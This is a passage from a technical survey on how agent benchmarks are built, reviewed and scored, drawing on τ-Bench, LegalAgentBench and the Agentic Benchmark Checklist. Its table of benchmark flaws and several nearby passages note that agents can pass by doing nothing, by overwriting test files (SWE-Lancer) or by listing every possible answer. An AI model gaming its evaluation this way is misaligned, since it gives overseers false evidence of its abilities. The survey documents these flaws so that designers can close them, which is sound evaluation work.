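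Wen and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 mini remove the same kinds of information from complete queries. To see whether the results resembled real first queries, they showed GPT-4o pairs of one real and one generated query and asked it to pick the generated one. It was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but GPT-4o is a 2024 model and may not be a good judge. Wen and colleagues also checked the queries they generated for their experiments, and revised 6% to sound more natural and 8% to obscure the technical terms properly.

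They gave the complete and incomplete queries to three agents. Leaving out even one important detail made the answers significantly worse at meeting the original need. But the two agents that cite their sources supported their claims about as well as before, so they were mostly giving well-supported answers to a slightly different question. All three agents tended to fill the gaps with assumptions from their training, and even when they noticed that something was missing, they often carried on without asking the user.

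Real first queries thus leave out information, while the rewrites in LegalAgentBench and MCP-Bench are supposed to keep all of it and add conversational padding. A benchmark with one stored answer can hardly omit these details, because the answer depends on them. Its questions can sound like real requests, but they will be more complete than many of them.

One way around this is to let a simulated user hold back some details and supply them when the agent asks, as in τ²-Bench. The task can then start from a vague request and still have a fixed answer. This setup also rewards agents that ask for missing details, which a single written question cannot do.

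Technical terms are a partial exception, because a designer can sometimes replace one with a plain description without changing the answer. A user who doesn't know the term "restricted high consumption" might ask about a court ban on luxury spending, and the agent would have to connect that description with the right table. But the description must not fit any other table. LegalAgentBench has four tables of enforcement and penalty cases, and a vaguer phrase such as "trouble with the courts" could refer to most of them.

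## What human review catches and misses

In the last step of building LegalAgentBench, people check every question, solution path and answer. A program has already run the tool calls, so most remaining faults are ones that running the calls can't reveal, such as a question that no longer matches its solution path. Whether reviewers find these faults depends on what they do with each task and what they can compare it with.

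### Checking every task

Li and colleagues publish guidelines that ask their reviewers to:

- call the tools themselves, correct the stored answer if theirs differs, and compare results with authoritative sources
- confirm that the original and rewritten questions lead to the same answer, and reword any question that sounds unnatural
- make sure that the laws and cases cited in tasks such as the defence statements are accurate, current and relevant
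- consult official documents when in doubt, ideally together with legal experts

Senior reviewers recheck the work over several rounds. Reviewers settle disagreements by discussion and record the final decision.

A reviewer who reruns the tools should catch a stored answer that came from a wrong input. They can't catch a court case missing from the database this way, because they search the same tables as the program. Comparing the results with outside sources could reveal the missing case, but for a question about a company's total restrictions, the reviewer would have to search the court records by hand.

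Comparing the rewritten question with the original is a weaker check if one person reads both. A reviewer who has just read the original Lantern Foods question knows it is about the parent company, and will probably read "the company" in the rewrite that way too. It would be safer to have one reviewer answer the rewritten question without seeing the original or the path. The guidelines require reviewers to work out answers independently, but don't specify whether they may look at the path first.

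The question about courts near the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court contains half of its own answer, yet it passes every check on the list because the tools return both courts, the two versions of the question agree, and the wording is natural. The list also lacks a check for whether an agent could get credit without doing the work. By contrast, a reviewer who reran the call in the published defence-statement example would have noticed the wrong tool. That error may be a slip in the write-up and not in the dataset.

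Li and colleagues give no error, agreement or rejection rates, so readers can't tell how many tasks the reviewers corrected or estimate how many faults they missed.

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more formal review process. The benchmark tests whether a model can plan its tool calls, and it includes 1,109 base cases that ask for a complete plan. Two members of a three-author team independently check that each base case is solvable, that the tools and their inputs are correctly defined, and that later calls fit what earlier calls return. The third member settles disagreements. If someone corrects a case, an author who didn't make the correction checks the whole case again to catch any new faults.

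The third reviewer helps only when the first two disagree, so a fault that both miss goes into the benchmark. These reviewers also have less to check against than LegalAgentBench's did. For four of the six data sources, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote harder versions of existing tasks and simulated what the tools would return. Reviewers can't rerun a simulated call, so they can only judge whether its output is plausible and consistent with the rest of the task.

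The other 3,100 cases include variants of existing ones, and these variants can have new faults. In 1,500 of them, an LLM adds two to ten tools meant to be useless distractions. If one of these tools turns out to be useful, the model being tested may be able to solve the task in a way that the reviewers of the base case never saw. Like Li and colleagues, Sun and colleagues give no agreement or rejection rates in their account of the review.

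### Auditing a sample

Checking every task removes faults but doesn't measure how many remain. Auditing a random sample gives an estimate of that number. Zhang and colleagues judged only 57% of the question-answer pairs in 16 older question sets correct. They then applied the same procedure to 300 questions from their own KGQAGen-10k and found 289 correct. The other 11 (3.7%) are consistent with a true fault rate of about 2% to 6.5%, or roughly 220 to 700 of the 10,787 questions, and nearly all of those remain after the audit.

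Annotators in an audit also find only the problems their criteria cover. The 9.4% of test questions that contain their own answer come from the same dataset. Zhang and colleagues split the dataset at random, so a sample of 300 should include about 28 such questions. The annotators marked only 11 questions of any kind as wrong, so they must have accepted most of the questions that contain their own answer. The stored answers to these questions probably are correct, but the questions are useless as a test.

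Another result suggests the audit may have missed some faults. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the facts that support each test question, and its first answer was still wrong on 7.8% of the questions, about twice the fault rate in the audit. Some of these errors are surely GPT-4o's own, but the questions it failed would have been worth checking for more faults.

When Cattaneo and colleagues had outside annotators compare 150 GTSQA questions with their queries, two to a question, the annotators also rated each question for fluency and clarity. Five questions came from each of the 14 types of question, and the other 80 came at random from the rest of the test set. Unlike the other teams, Cattaneo and colleagues report how often the annotators agreed:

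| Criterion | Ratings of "no issue" or full match | Annotators gave the same rating | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 77% | 67% | 63% |
| Clarity | 92% | 85% | 84% |
| Match with the query | 85% | 76% | 74% |

The last column is the agreement two people would reach by rating at random in the same proportions as the annotators. Because most ratings were favourable, two such people would agree most of the time, and the annotators agreed only slightly more often.

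The clarity figures imply that at least one annotator saw a problem in 22 of the 150 questions, but both did in only three. That makes 25 complaints, of which only six were matched by the other annotator. If all 25 were right, each annotator found only about a quarter of the unclear questions, and both missed roughly 30 more. More likely, many of the complaints were matters of taste. Either way, one person's verdict on whether a question is clear is weak evidence, and readers can't see how weak if a team reports only the final decisions.

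### The faults in τ-Bench

The best evidence of what human reviewers miss comes from τ-Bench, the customer-service benchmark that preceded τ²-Bench. It was released in June 2024 with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks, all written by hand. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers of leading models used it to report how well their models worked as agents.

Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, reviewed every task again. They estimated that wrong reference answers and contradictions limited an agent to about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks. The reference answers went wrong in several ways:

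| Reference answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Send a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight | The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither |
| Exchange an item for the identical item | The policy requires a different version of the product |
| Book seats for Aarav Sanchez and Evelyn Wilson | The passengers in the request are Raj Sanchez and Liam Wilson |
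| Make a booking with no checked bags | A booking with three free bags is equally valid |
| Change nothing | The customer asked for new flight dates and named a card to pay with |

The instructions were also incomplete for 31 of the 50 airline tasks and 53 of the 115 shop tasks. In one, the customer wants to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and the benchmark accepts only one of them.

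Reviewers can't find most of these faults by reading the task alone. They have to open the customer's record to see that "the credit card" could mean either of two cards, and find the rule about delays to see the problem with the certificate. Even careful reviewers can miss a conflict between documents if they check each one separately.

Running the reference calls wouldn't have caught the forbidden certificate either, because the database accepted it. A successful run shows that the tools allow the calls, but some of a task's rules can exist only as text. Generating the tasks from tool sequences would have prevented some of the other faults. A program that fills in the request and the reference calls from the same record wouldn't list different passengers in each.

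The number of faulty airline tasks depends on what counts as a fault:

| Faulty airline tasks | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 8 | The correction changed a call or substantially rewrote the instructions (Keren and colleagues) |
| About 15 | Implied by the 70% limit on scores (Cuadron and colleagues) |
| 24 | Known issues in the grading or the task description (Princeton's HAL project) |
| 31 | The instructions lack detail (Cuadron and colleagues) |

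The 24 come from Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a leaderboard for AI agents. It lists the kinds of problems above, as well as tasks set on dates that have already passed, making the requested action impossible. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* ranks agents on the remaining 26 tasks.

The best agent scores 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 clean ones. The gap between the best and worst agents is 38 points on the full set and 51 on the clean tasks, so the faulty tasks also made the agents look more alike. Each leaderboard has 13 agents. If they are the same 13, they passed about 25% of the 24 excluded tasks on average. Some of these tasks are therefore vague rather than impossible, and an agent can pass them by guessing what the author meant or by making the same mistake.

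Faults can also change the ranking. Cuadron and colleagues ran three models from 2025 on the original tasks and on their corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, and averaged three runs of each:

| Model | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49% | 59% | 64% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 79% | 77% | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 72% | 73% | 82% |

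GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks after they were corrected. One possible reason is that an agent that follows the policy strictly loses the most when the reference answers violate it. The new versions may be easier as well as fairer, since Cuadron and colleagues added detail to the instructions.

Reviewers' corrections are judgements too. In one task, reviewers removed two flight searches and a calculation from the reference calls because the request didn't need them. This makes the reference tidier but can't affect a score that depends only on the final state of the database. In another, they replaced a change to a booking with a cancellation and a new booking because they considered changing the airport directly "brittle". Another reviewer might have kept the original change.

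When Sierra released τ³-Bench, the successor to τ²-Bench, in 2026, Barres and colleagues included corrections to the airline, shop and telecom tasks. Many came from an Amazon audit of τ²-Bench, and others from users, including Anthropic. The corrections fix wrong expected actions, resolve ambiguities and tighten the scoring. The telecom tasks needed corrections even though a program had assembled them and tested every solution. The announcement describes the fixes for all three domains together, so it is unclear whether the telecom problems were in the wording, the policy or the tests.

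### How many faulty tasks remain

A short calculation shows how much a review can achieve. Suppose a program generates N tasks and a share e of them is faulty. Reviewers find and remove a share s of the faulty tasks, and they keep all the sound ones. They remove esN tasks, so N(1 − es) remain, of which e(1 − s)N are faulty. The share of faulty tasks in the finished benchmark is therefore

e(1 − s) / (1 − es)

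If 20% of 1,000 tasks are faulty (e = 0.2) and reviewers catch 80% of those (s = 0.8), they remove 160 faulty tasks and miss 40. That leaves 840 tasks, of which 4.8% are faulty. At that rate, a benchmark of 300 tasks would contain about 14 faulty ones.

The table gives the result for other values.

| Faulty before review (e) | Reviewers catch 50% | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
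| 5% | 2.6% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 11.1% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 25.0% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

If 40% of tasks are faulty before review instead of 5%, the share of faulty tasks in the finished benchmark is about 10 to 12 times as high with the same reviewers. Automatic checks before review are therefore worthwhile even if people review every task.

If reviewers repair faulty tasks instead of removing them, the total stays at N and the share still faulty is e(1 − s), or 4% in the example. This assumes that every repair works.

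Designers rarely know e or s, but TaskBench allows a rough estimate. Shen and colleagues kept 60–63% of their generated tasks, then found faults in about 12% of a sample of the kept tasks. If every discarded task was faulty, about 46% of the original pool was faulty and filtering removed about 84% of the faulty tasks. If some discarded tasks were sound, both figures would be lower.

A second reviewer helps if they miss different faults from the first. If each independently catches 80% of faults, together they would catch 1 − 0.2² = 96%, which reduces the 4.8% to 1%. But any number of reviewers would miss the two-card problem in τ-Bench if they read the instructions without opening the customer's record. A second reviewer adds more by checking in a different way, such as solving the task instead of reading it.

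Faults that survive review are probably more common in tasks with more hops. If each hop has a 5% chance of introducing a fault, 5% of one-hop tasks and 23% of five-hop tasks are faulty before review. If reviewers catch and remove 80% of the faulty tasks at each length, 1% of the remaining one-hop tasks and 5.5% of the remaining five-hop tasks are still faulty. LegalAgentBench has only 20 five-hop tasks, so about one would be faulty, which would lower a perfect agent's score on the hardest level by five points.

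### An agent as the reviewer

Keren and colleagues replace most of the human work on τᶜ-Bench with automatic checks. A program first confirms that every input has a value, the customers and bookings exist, the database has the right format, and the reference calls run. An LLM then compares the instructions with the company's policy, which would have exposed the forbidden certificate. Finally, a verifier agent tries to solve the task by talking to the simulated customer.

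The verifier attempts the task using a list of the reference calls, and the task passes if the database ends in the right state. The program hides some of the inputs in the list and can also shuffle the order of the calls. In the reported runs it hid 30% of each call's inputs, rounded up, so every call that had inputs was missing at least one. With the full list, the verifier could copy the calls without reading the request, but with no list it might fail a sound task just because the task is hard.

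If a task fails, an LLM gets the error and tries to repair it. If that doesn't work, the program generates the task again, and after repeated failures it switches to another tool sequence. Generating, hardening and checking a task costs about $2.50, and the whole benchmark costs $725, including the earlier sampling stages.

Keren and colleagues tested the verifier on tasks from τ²-Bench, using τ-Bench Verified to identify the faulty ones. They counted a task as valid if τ-Bench Verified left it unchanged, and as invalid if it changed a call or substantially rewrote the instructions. They excluded tasks with minor corrections. In the table, precision is the share of tasks the verifier passed that were valid, and recall is the share of valid tasks that it passed.

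| Domain | Tasks | Invalid tasks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Shop | 86 | 9 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

The verifier caught all eight invalid airline tasks, so s in the formula was 100%. The shop figures correspond to it passing 64 valid tasks and two invalid ones, so it caught seven of the nine invalid tasks and s was 78%.

Keren and colleagues conclude that a task that passes is almost certainly valid, but precision depends on the pool as well as on the verifier. Nearly 90% of the shop tasks were valid to begin with, so a verifier that passed everything would have had a precision of 0.90. To apply the result to another pool, the formula needs one more term, r, for the share of sound tasks that the verifier keeps:

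e(1 − s) / (e(1 − s) + (1 − e)r)

With the shop figures, s = 0.78 and r = 0.83, the verifier would reduce the share of faulty tasks in a pool from 20% to 6%, or from 40% to 15%. New tasks written by an LLM could easily have fault rates that high, though earlier checks in the pipeline would remove some of the faults before the tasks reached the verifier.

The catch rates are also very uncertain because the test had only 17 invalid tasks. Catching eight out of eight is consistent with a true rate as low as 63%, and catching seven out of nine is consistent with anything from 40% to 97%. If the check caught only 40% of invalid tasks, a pool that began 40% invalid would still be about a third invalid afterward.

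The labels are doubtful. Keren and colleagues count 42 airline tasks as unchanged, but Cuadron and colleagues found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions lacked detail and that τ²-Bench had inherited the problem, so some of the 42 probably lack detail too. If the verifier passed those tasks, its precision is lower than reported, and if it rejected them, its recall is higher than reported.

Among flawed tasks, the verifier seems most likely to pass vague ones. If the list of calls includes the identifier of the right credit card, the agent never has to ask which card the customer means. If the program hides the identifier, the agent can still guess. With two cards to choose from and the two attempts allowed in the reported settings, it would guess right at least once 75% of the time. The verifier shows that an agent with hints can solve the task, but an agent under evaluation has no hints,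 so it needs a request with only one reasonable reading.

The test also used faults made by people, but an LLM writes the new tasks. Gemini 3 Flash both writes and verifies them, so it could misunderstand a policy rule the same way both times. Keren and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how much the results depend on the choice of model.

The verifier also rejects 17–25% of valid tasks. These are probably harder on average, since the agent failed them even with hints. Removing them makes the benchmark easier, perhaps especially for Gemini 3 Flash. Keren and colleagues then make the tasks harder again and run the verifier on the result.

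Keren and colleagues manually reviewed the 15 finished tasks that none of their 11 combinations of agent and simulated customer had solved, one for the airline and seven each for the shop and telecom. They judged all 15 valid and attributed the failures to the agents. Reviewing unsolved tasks is an efficient use of time because they are the most suspicious. But it misses faulty tasks that at least one combination passes, which the HAL scores suggest are common. If each combination had an independent 25% chance of passing a faulty task, at least one would pass it 96% of the time, and the task would not be reviewed.

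## Scoring answers and intermediate steps

A program that runs a solution path records what every call returns, and all of these values can serve as a scoring key. The final answer shows whether an agent finished the task, and the earlier values show how far it got if it didn't.

### Keywords from the solution path

LegalAgentBench takes its scoring keywords from these tool results. For task i, let Kᵢ be the set of keywords, Oᵢ the agent's output, and Mᵢ the keywords in Kᵢ that appear in Oᵢ. The score is

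sᵢ = |Mᵢ| / |Kᵢ|

Li and colleagues use this formula to compute a success rate, where Kᵢ contains only the keywords of the answer, and a process rate, where Kᵢ also contains keywords from the intermediate steps. They report the average of each over all tasks.

The question about courts near the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court has two answer keywords, the full names of that court and the Beijing Shijingshan District People's Court. Its one intermediate keyword is "Shijingshan District, Beijing". Applying the formula to some possible replies gives these scores:

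| Reply | Success rate | Process rate |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the name of the court in the question | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Names both courts | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Names both courts and the district | 2/2 | 3/3 |
| Lists every court in Beijing | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Says that neither of the two courts is in the area | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| Gives both courts by their usual short names | 0/2 | 0/3 |

A program could stop the first reply from earning half the success score by removing from Kᵢ every keyword that the question contains.

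The formula does not penalize wrong items, and a plain text search ignores negation and misses correct answers that are worded differently. In the spending-restriction task, "3.5 million yuan" would not match 3546224, and "3,546,224" would match only if the program removed the commas first.

Because the formula gives partial credit, an agent can have a success rate of 79% without solving 79% of the tasks. The success rate is close to the share of tasks solved when most tasks have a single keyword. The three-hop tasks average 1.2 answer keywords, so at least 48 of the 60 have only one. The writing tasks average more than ten, and a draft defence statement could contain all its keywords and still argue the case badly.

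Li and colleagues also tried BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. It barely separated the agents, though it should help with paraphrases. With the ReAct method, Llama 3.1 8B had a success rate of 24% and GPT-4o 79%, while their BERTScores were 0.70 and 0.84. An answer that names the wrong court is almost identical to one that names the right court. They therefore recommend the two keyword measures.

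### What the process rate measures

The process rate is meant to distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that never got started. It does this best for agents that write a full plan at the start and never revise it. Working this way on five-hop tasks, GLM-4-Plus found only 12% of the answer keywords, but its process rate was 34%.

Intermediate keywords make up about 6% of all keywords for one-hop tasks, 50% for two-hop tasks and 70–77% for three- to five-hop tasks. The process rate therefore measures nearly the same thing as the success rate on one-hop tasks, but mostly measures intermediate steps on tasks with three to five hops.

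Li and colleagues conclude that GLM-4-Plus has a higher process rate than GPT-4o "across all tasks", although GPT-4o has the higher success rate with ReAct. (GLM-4-Plus comes from Zhipu AI, where some of the researchers work.) These are the ReAct results for the two 2024 models:

| | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops | Writing | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus, process | 0.932 | 0.784 | 0.623 | 0.579 | 0.403 | 0.627 | 0.728 |
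| GPT-4o, process | 0.934 | 0.794 | 0.640 | 0.483 | 0.488 | 0.512 | 0.720 |
| GLM-4-Plus, success | 0.913 | 0.810 | 0.642 | 0.617 | 0.430 | 0.766 | 0.750 |
| GPT-4o, success | 0.926 | 0.840 | 0.750 | 0.642 | 0.612 | 0.654 | 0.791 |

GLM-4-Plus leads on the overall process rate by less than one point. GPT-4o scores higher on tasks with one, two, three and five hops, but GLM-4-Plus makes up the difference on the 40 four-hop tasks and the 20 writing tasks. The claim holds for the overall averages of all three methods Li and colleagues tested, but not for every task type.

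In the table, GPT-4o has a success rate of 0.642 on four-hop tasks but a process rate of only 0.483, so it gave the final values more reliably than the intermediate ones, even though an agent normally needs the intermediate values to reach the end. GPT-4o may sometimes have found another route, but a simpler explanation is that Li and colleagues look for the keywords in the answer, and a concise answer leaves out the steps. The second and third replies about the Beijing courts differ in the same way. An agent's process rate therefore depends partly on how much it explains. Searching the tool results the agent received would be a better test of its progress.

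Even a sound measure of progress can be much higher than the success rate. In *GISAgentBench* (2026), whose tasks come from people who work with maps and spatial data, agents carried out 68–83% of the required operations but solved only 12–33% of the tasks. The two measures ranked the agents almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but a reader who saw only the progress scores would greatly overestimate how often the agents produce a correct result.

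### Comparing the final state

τ-Bench, like its successor τ²-Bench, scores agents on the final state of the database. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) multiply two values that are each 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The value r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the expected one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. In one shop task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only the return or the exchange is possible, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the return is its only change to the database and its messages contain "54.04" and "41.64".

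The method requires each task to have exactly one right outcome. To check this, Yao and colleagues ran every shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and inspected the ones it rarely or never solved, but some wrong reference answers remained. They also acknowledge that an agent can pass without doing the job properly. If the agent returned the bottle without asking the customer to confirm, it would break the shop's policy, but the database would end up the same as after a correct return. τ-Bench can also check particular calls and messages, but Keren and colleagues point out that for most tasks these checks don't count toward the main score.

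A more serious problem is that an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 19 of the 50 airline tasks (38%) ask for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns empty replies passes these tasks. It scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o (35%). An agent that passed all 19 and scored 50% overall would have completed only 6 of the other 31.

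A final-state check must also catch unwanted changes. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents on copies of four workplace services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It saves every table before and after the run and lists all the records that the agent added, deleted or modified. Each task has a set of assertions about this list. In one task, the agent must delete a misfiled document and tag the correctly filed copy, so one assertion checks the deletion and another checks the tag. An agent that satisfies only some of the assertions gets partial credit, but if it makes any other change, such as deleting an unrelated file, it scores zero for the whole task. The check ignores changes to fields that the designers chose to exclude, such as timestamps.

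τ-Bench, by Yao and colleagues, requires the whole database to match the expected state, which would also expose an unrelated change, although Pysklo and colleagues criticize it for checking only the target state. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write programs to operate nine apps, tests for both completion and unintended changes.

Agent-Diff reports both a pass rate and a score that gives partial credit for each assertion, and the two measures rank models differently. Grok 4.1 Fast had a slightly higher partial-credit score than Gemini 3 Flash, 74.9 versus 73.8, but completed only 52% of the tasks, compared with Gemini's 67%. Giving the agents documentation for the service they were using raised the average pass rate by 7.0 points, but raised the partial-credit score by only 2.4, which could be due to chance.

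### Comparing the calls

A final-state check can't score most LegalAgentBench tasks, because looking up a court leaves the database unchanged, so every agent would pass. Fang and colleagues faced the same problem when filtering training data for AgentScaler. They normally keep a run if the final database is correct, but for read-only tasks they require the agent's tools and inputs to match the reference sequence exactly.

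Exact matching rejects many correct runs. In the Beijing task, the reference path looks up the court and then searches its district. Several other approaches would be just as good:

- The agent could pass the court's street address to the address tool to get the district, which adds a call.
- An agent that already knew the court was in Shijingshan could search the district straight away.
- The agent could request the court's whole record instead of only its location, which changes an input but not the result.

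The number of valid orders also grows quickly when parts of a task are independent. Suppose an agent has to list and add up the penalties for each of two companies, then subtract one total from the other. The first four calls form two independent pairs, which the agent can interleave in six ways, but exact matching accepts only one of these orders.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* compares calls as parsed code rather than as text, which removes differences in formatting. This does not help when an agent calls tools in a different order or chooses different tools.

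One alternative is to combine the two kinds of check. *EnvFactory* trains agents with the reward

R = α·R_traj + (1 − α)·R_state − γ·P_length

where R_traj measures how well the calls match the reference sequence, R_state tests the final database, P_length penalizes unnecessarily long runs, and α and γ set the weights. A valid run that takes a different route loses some credit instead of failing outright. *TIER* (2026), another training method, drops the reference sequence altogether. It rewards well-formed calls, valid inputs, successful execution and a correct answer. In its experiments, rewarding similarity to one reference path failed on tasks with longer chains because it penalized valid alternatives, and rewarding only the outcome gave the model too little feedback. A benchmark doesn't have to teach the agent anything, so the lack of feedback matters less there.

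Another option is to keep more than one reference path. For each task, CORE (2025) stores a set of acceptable paths that people have verified. Its efficiency score takes the longest acceptable path that is no longer than the agent's run and divides that path's length by the run's length. *DetourBench* (2026) points out that this can give a shorter run a lower score. If the acceptable paths have 3 and 10 calls, a 10-call run scores 10/10 and a 9-call run scores 3/9. A two-call solution gets no score, because no acceptable path is that short. *DetourBench* instead computes the smallest number of actions that can solve each task and compares agents with that.

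*AgentLens* (2026) builds its references by merging two or more successful agent runs on the same programming task into a tree. Shared steps become one branch, and different strategies split off. This finds routes that the designers didn't think of, but it can also include bad ones, because a run that passed by luck becomes a reference for others.

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares only which tools a run used. Its reference set contains the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs, and the score is the number of tools in both the run and the reference set divided by the number in either. The score ignores order and repetition, so it tolerates more variation, but it is lower for a run that succeeded with an unusual set of tools.

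### Evidence graphs

*Beyond Task Success* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) scores what each call reveals instead of comparing paths. Its benchmark, TAE-Bench, has 191 tasks that involve documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. Each task has an evidence graph whose nodes are facts, rules, intermediate results or required states. An arrow from one node to another means the first supports the second.

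In a task about expense claims, for example, one node is the content of the receipt for claim C04, and another is the policy's rule on alcohol. Both support a third node, which classifies the claim as alcohol. A program can check each node against the agent's tool results. The check for the receipt accepts either its text or a view of the image, so the agent can read it either way.

Three people solved each task independently, which gave 573 solutions. The team merged the evidence from these solutions, traced every item to its source, and added what was missing. The finished graphs average 62 nodes.

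The program gives each call one of four labels. A hypothetical run on claim C04 illustrates them:

| Call | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the receipt image | Effective | Finds new evidence |
| Opens the same image again | Repeat | Same tool and inputs as an earlier successful call |
| Extracts the receipt's text with another tool | Redundant | Finds nothing new |
| Tries to open a misspelled file name | Error | The call fails |
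| Reads the policy | Effective | Finds new evidence |
| Writes a script to classify the claim | Effective | A later useful call depends on it |
| Runs the script | Effective | Produces the classification |

The effective interaction rate is the share of effective calls, here 4/7 or 57%. Liu and colleagues calculate it for each successful run and average the results. The rate can differ between agents with the same accuracy. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each solved 28 of the 43 tasks that require working out a strategy, but GPT-6 Astra averaged 26 calls with an effective rate of 52%, while Kimi averaged 62 calls with a rate of 34%.

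The effective rate alone doesn't measure efficiency. If one agent reads 32 receipts one by one and another combines them into four images, every call in both runs can be effective. In a real task with 32 receipts, four models all reached the right result, using between 14 and 85 calls. The average covers only successful runs, so a weaker model's rate comes from a different and probably easier set of tasks. GPT-6 Sol solved only 35% of the strategy tasks but had a slightly higher effective rate than GPT-6 Astra, which solved 65%.

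The program can deny credit for useful work, such as checking a blurry receipt with a second tool. It labels that second call redundant unless the call finds new evidence or a later useful call depends on it. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a match doesn't prove the agent understood or used the evidence. They describe an audit in which two people label calls without seeing the program's labels, and they would accept a program that misses up to 10% of the useful calls, but their description doesn't include a measured rate.

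Building and evaluating TAE-Bench cost about $12,000, or $63 per task. For a generated task, the solution path serves as a first draft of such a graph, because each call's result and place in the chain are already known. People would still have to add evidence from other valid routes.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues found the do-nothing problem in τ-Bench while developing the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a list of checks for people who build or use agent benchmarks. It separates two conditions that a benchmark score depends on:

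- **Task validity** means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Shortcuts and impossible tasks both violate this.
- **Outcome validity** means that the scoring reports success if and only if the agent succeeded.

A third part of the checklist covers reporting, including whether the designers publish their data, state known weaknesses and compare agents with simple baselines.

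If a benchmark scores answers by text search, the search should handle negation, give no credit to an agent that lists every possible answer, and look for answers that are hard to guess. If it compares the environment's final state with a reference, the reference should include every state that a correct solution can reach, cover parts of the environment that should not change, and be complex enough that a trivial change can't match it.

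Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten with reporting. They then ran experiments to measure the effects. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Problem | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-Bench (airline) | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38 points too high |
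| WebArena (websites) | The text search ignores extra content, and an LLM judge accepts empty replies | 1.4–5.2% too high |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests vary the numbers but not the shape or memory layout of the data | About 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer (programming) | Agents can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites changed after release and broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low |

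The boundary between the two kinds of validity is not always clear. Zhu and colleagues first describe the do-nothing result in τ-Bench as a failure of task validity, because the agent needs no knowledge of airline rules. They later list it under the outcome checks, because an unchanged database is too easy to match. A designer could tighten the check by requiring the agent to look up the booking and explain the refusal, or change the task set by dropping the impossible tasks.

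The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack vulnerable websites. In one kind of attack, the attacker makes a database pause and infers its contents from the delay. The benchmark counted this attack as successful if the database log contained a SLEEP command, whether or not the command ran. Correcting this check removed an overestimate of 32.5%, and closing a separate shortcut lowered success rates by another 10%.

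Zhu and colleagues did not assess LegalAgentBench, but the replies to the Beijing question fail all three checks for text searches. The benchmark's construction does better on task validity. The checklist recommends an automatic solver to show that each task is possible, and running the solution path does that. However, it does not show whether an incorrect agent can also pass. A designer can test this with little effort before release by scoring three fake agents on every task: one that returns nothing, one that repeats the question, and one that prints every record it can reach.

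## Whether longer paths make harder tasks

Generators that start from chains of tool calls let designers set the length of each chain, which they often treat as a way to control difficulty. LegalAgentBench, whose tasks range from one to five hops, relies on this assumption. Its results support the assumption up to three hops, but less clearly beyond that.

### Results on LegalAgentBench

Li and colleagues tested eight models from 2023 and 2024 with three methods each. With Plan-and-Solve, the agent writes a complete plan and then carries it out. With Plan-and-Execute, it can revise the plan after each step. With ReAct, it chooses one call at a time. The table gives success rates for five of the 24 combinations and the average for all 24.

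| Model and method | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ReAct | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, Plan-and-Solve | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini, ReAct | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen-max, ReAct | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GLM-4, Plan-and-Solve | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Average of all 24 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
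| Number of tasks | 80 | 80 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

Scores for all 24 combinations fell from one hop to two and again from two to three, but 13 of them rose at a later step. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that every combination did worse as the number of hops rose. On average, the third hop lowered scores by 15 points and the fourth by less than two.

Some of this is noise, because the groups of tasks with longer paths are small. With 20 tasks, the standard error of a success rate is up to √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11, so GPT-4o's scores at four and five hops are indistinguishable. The tasks also come in pairs from the same path. If both tasks in a pair always succeeded or failed together, the 20 tasks would give no more information than ten, and the standard error would be up to 0.16.

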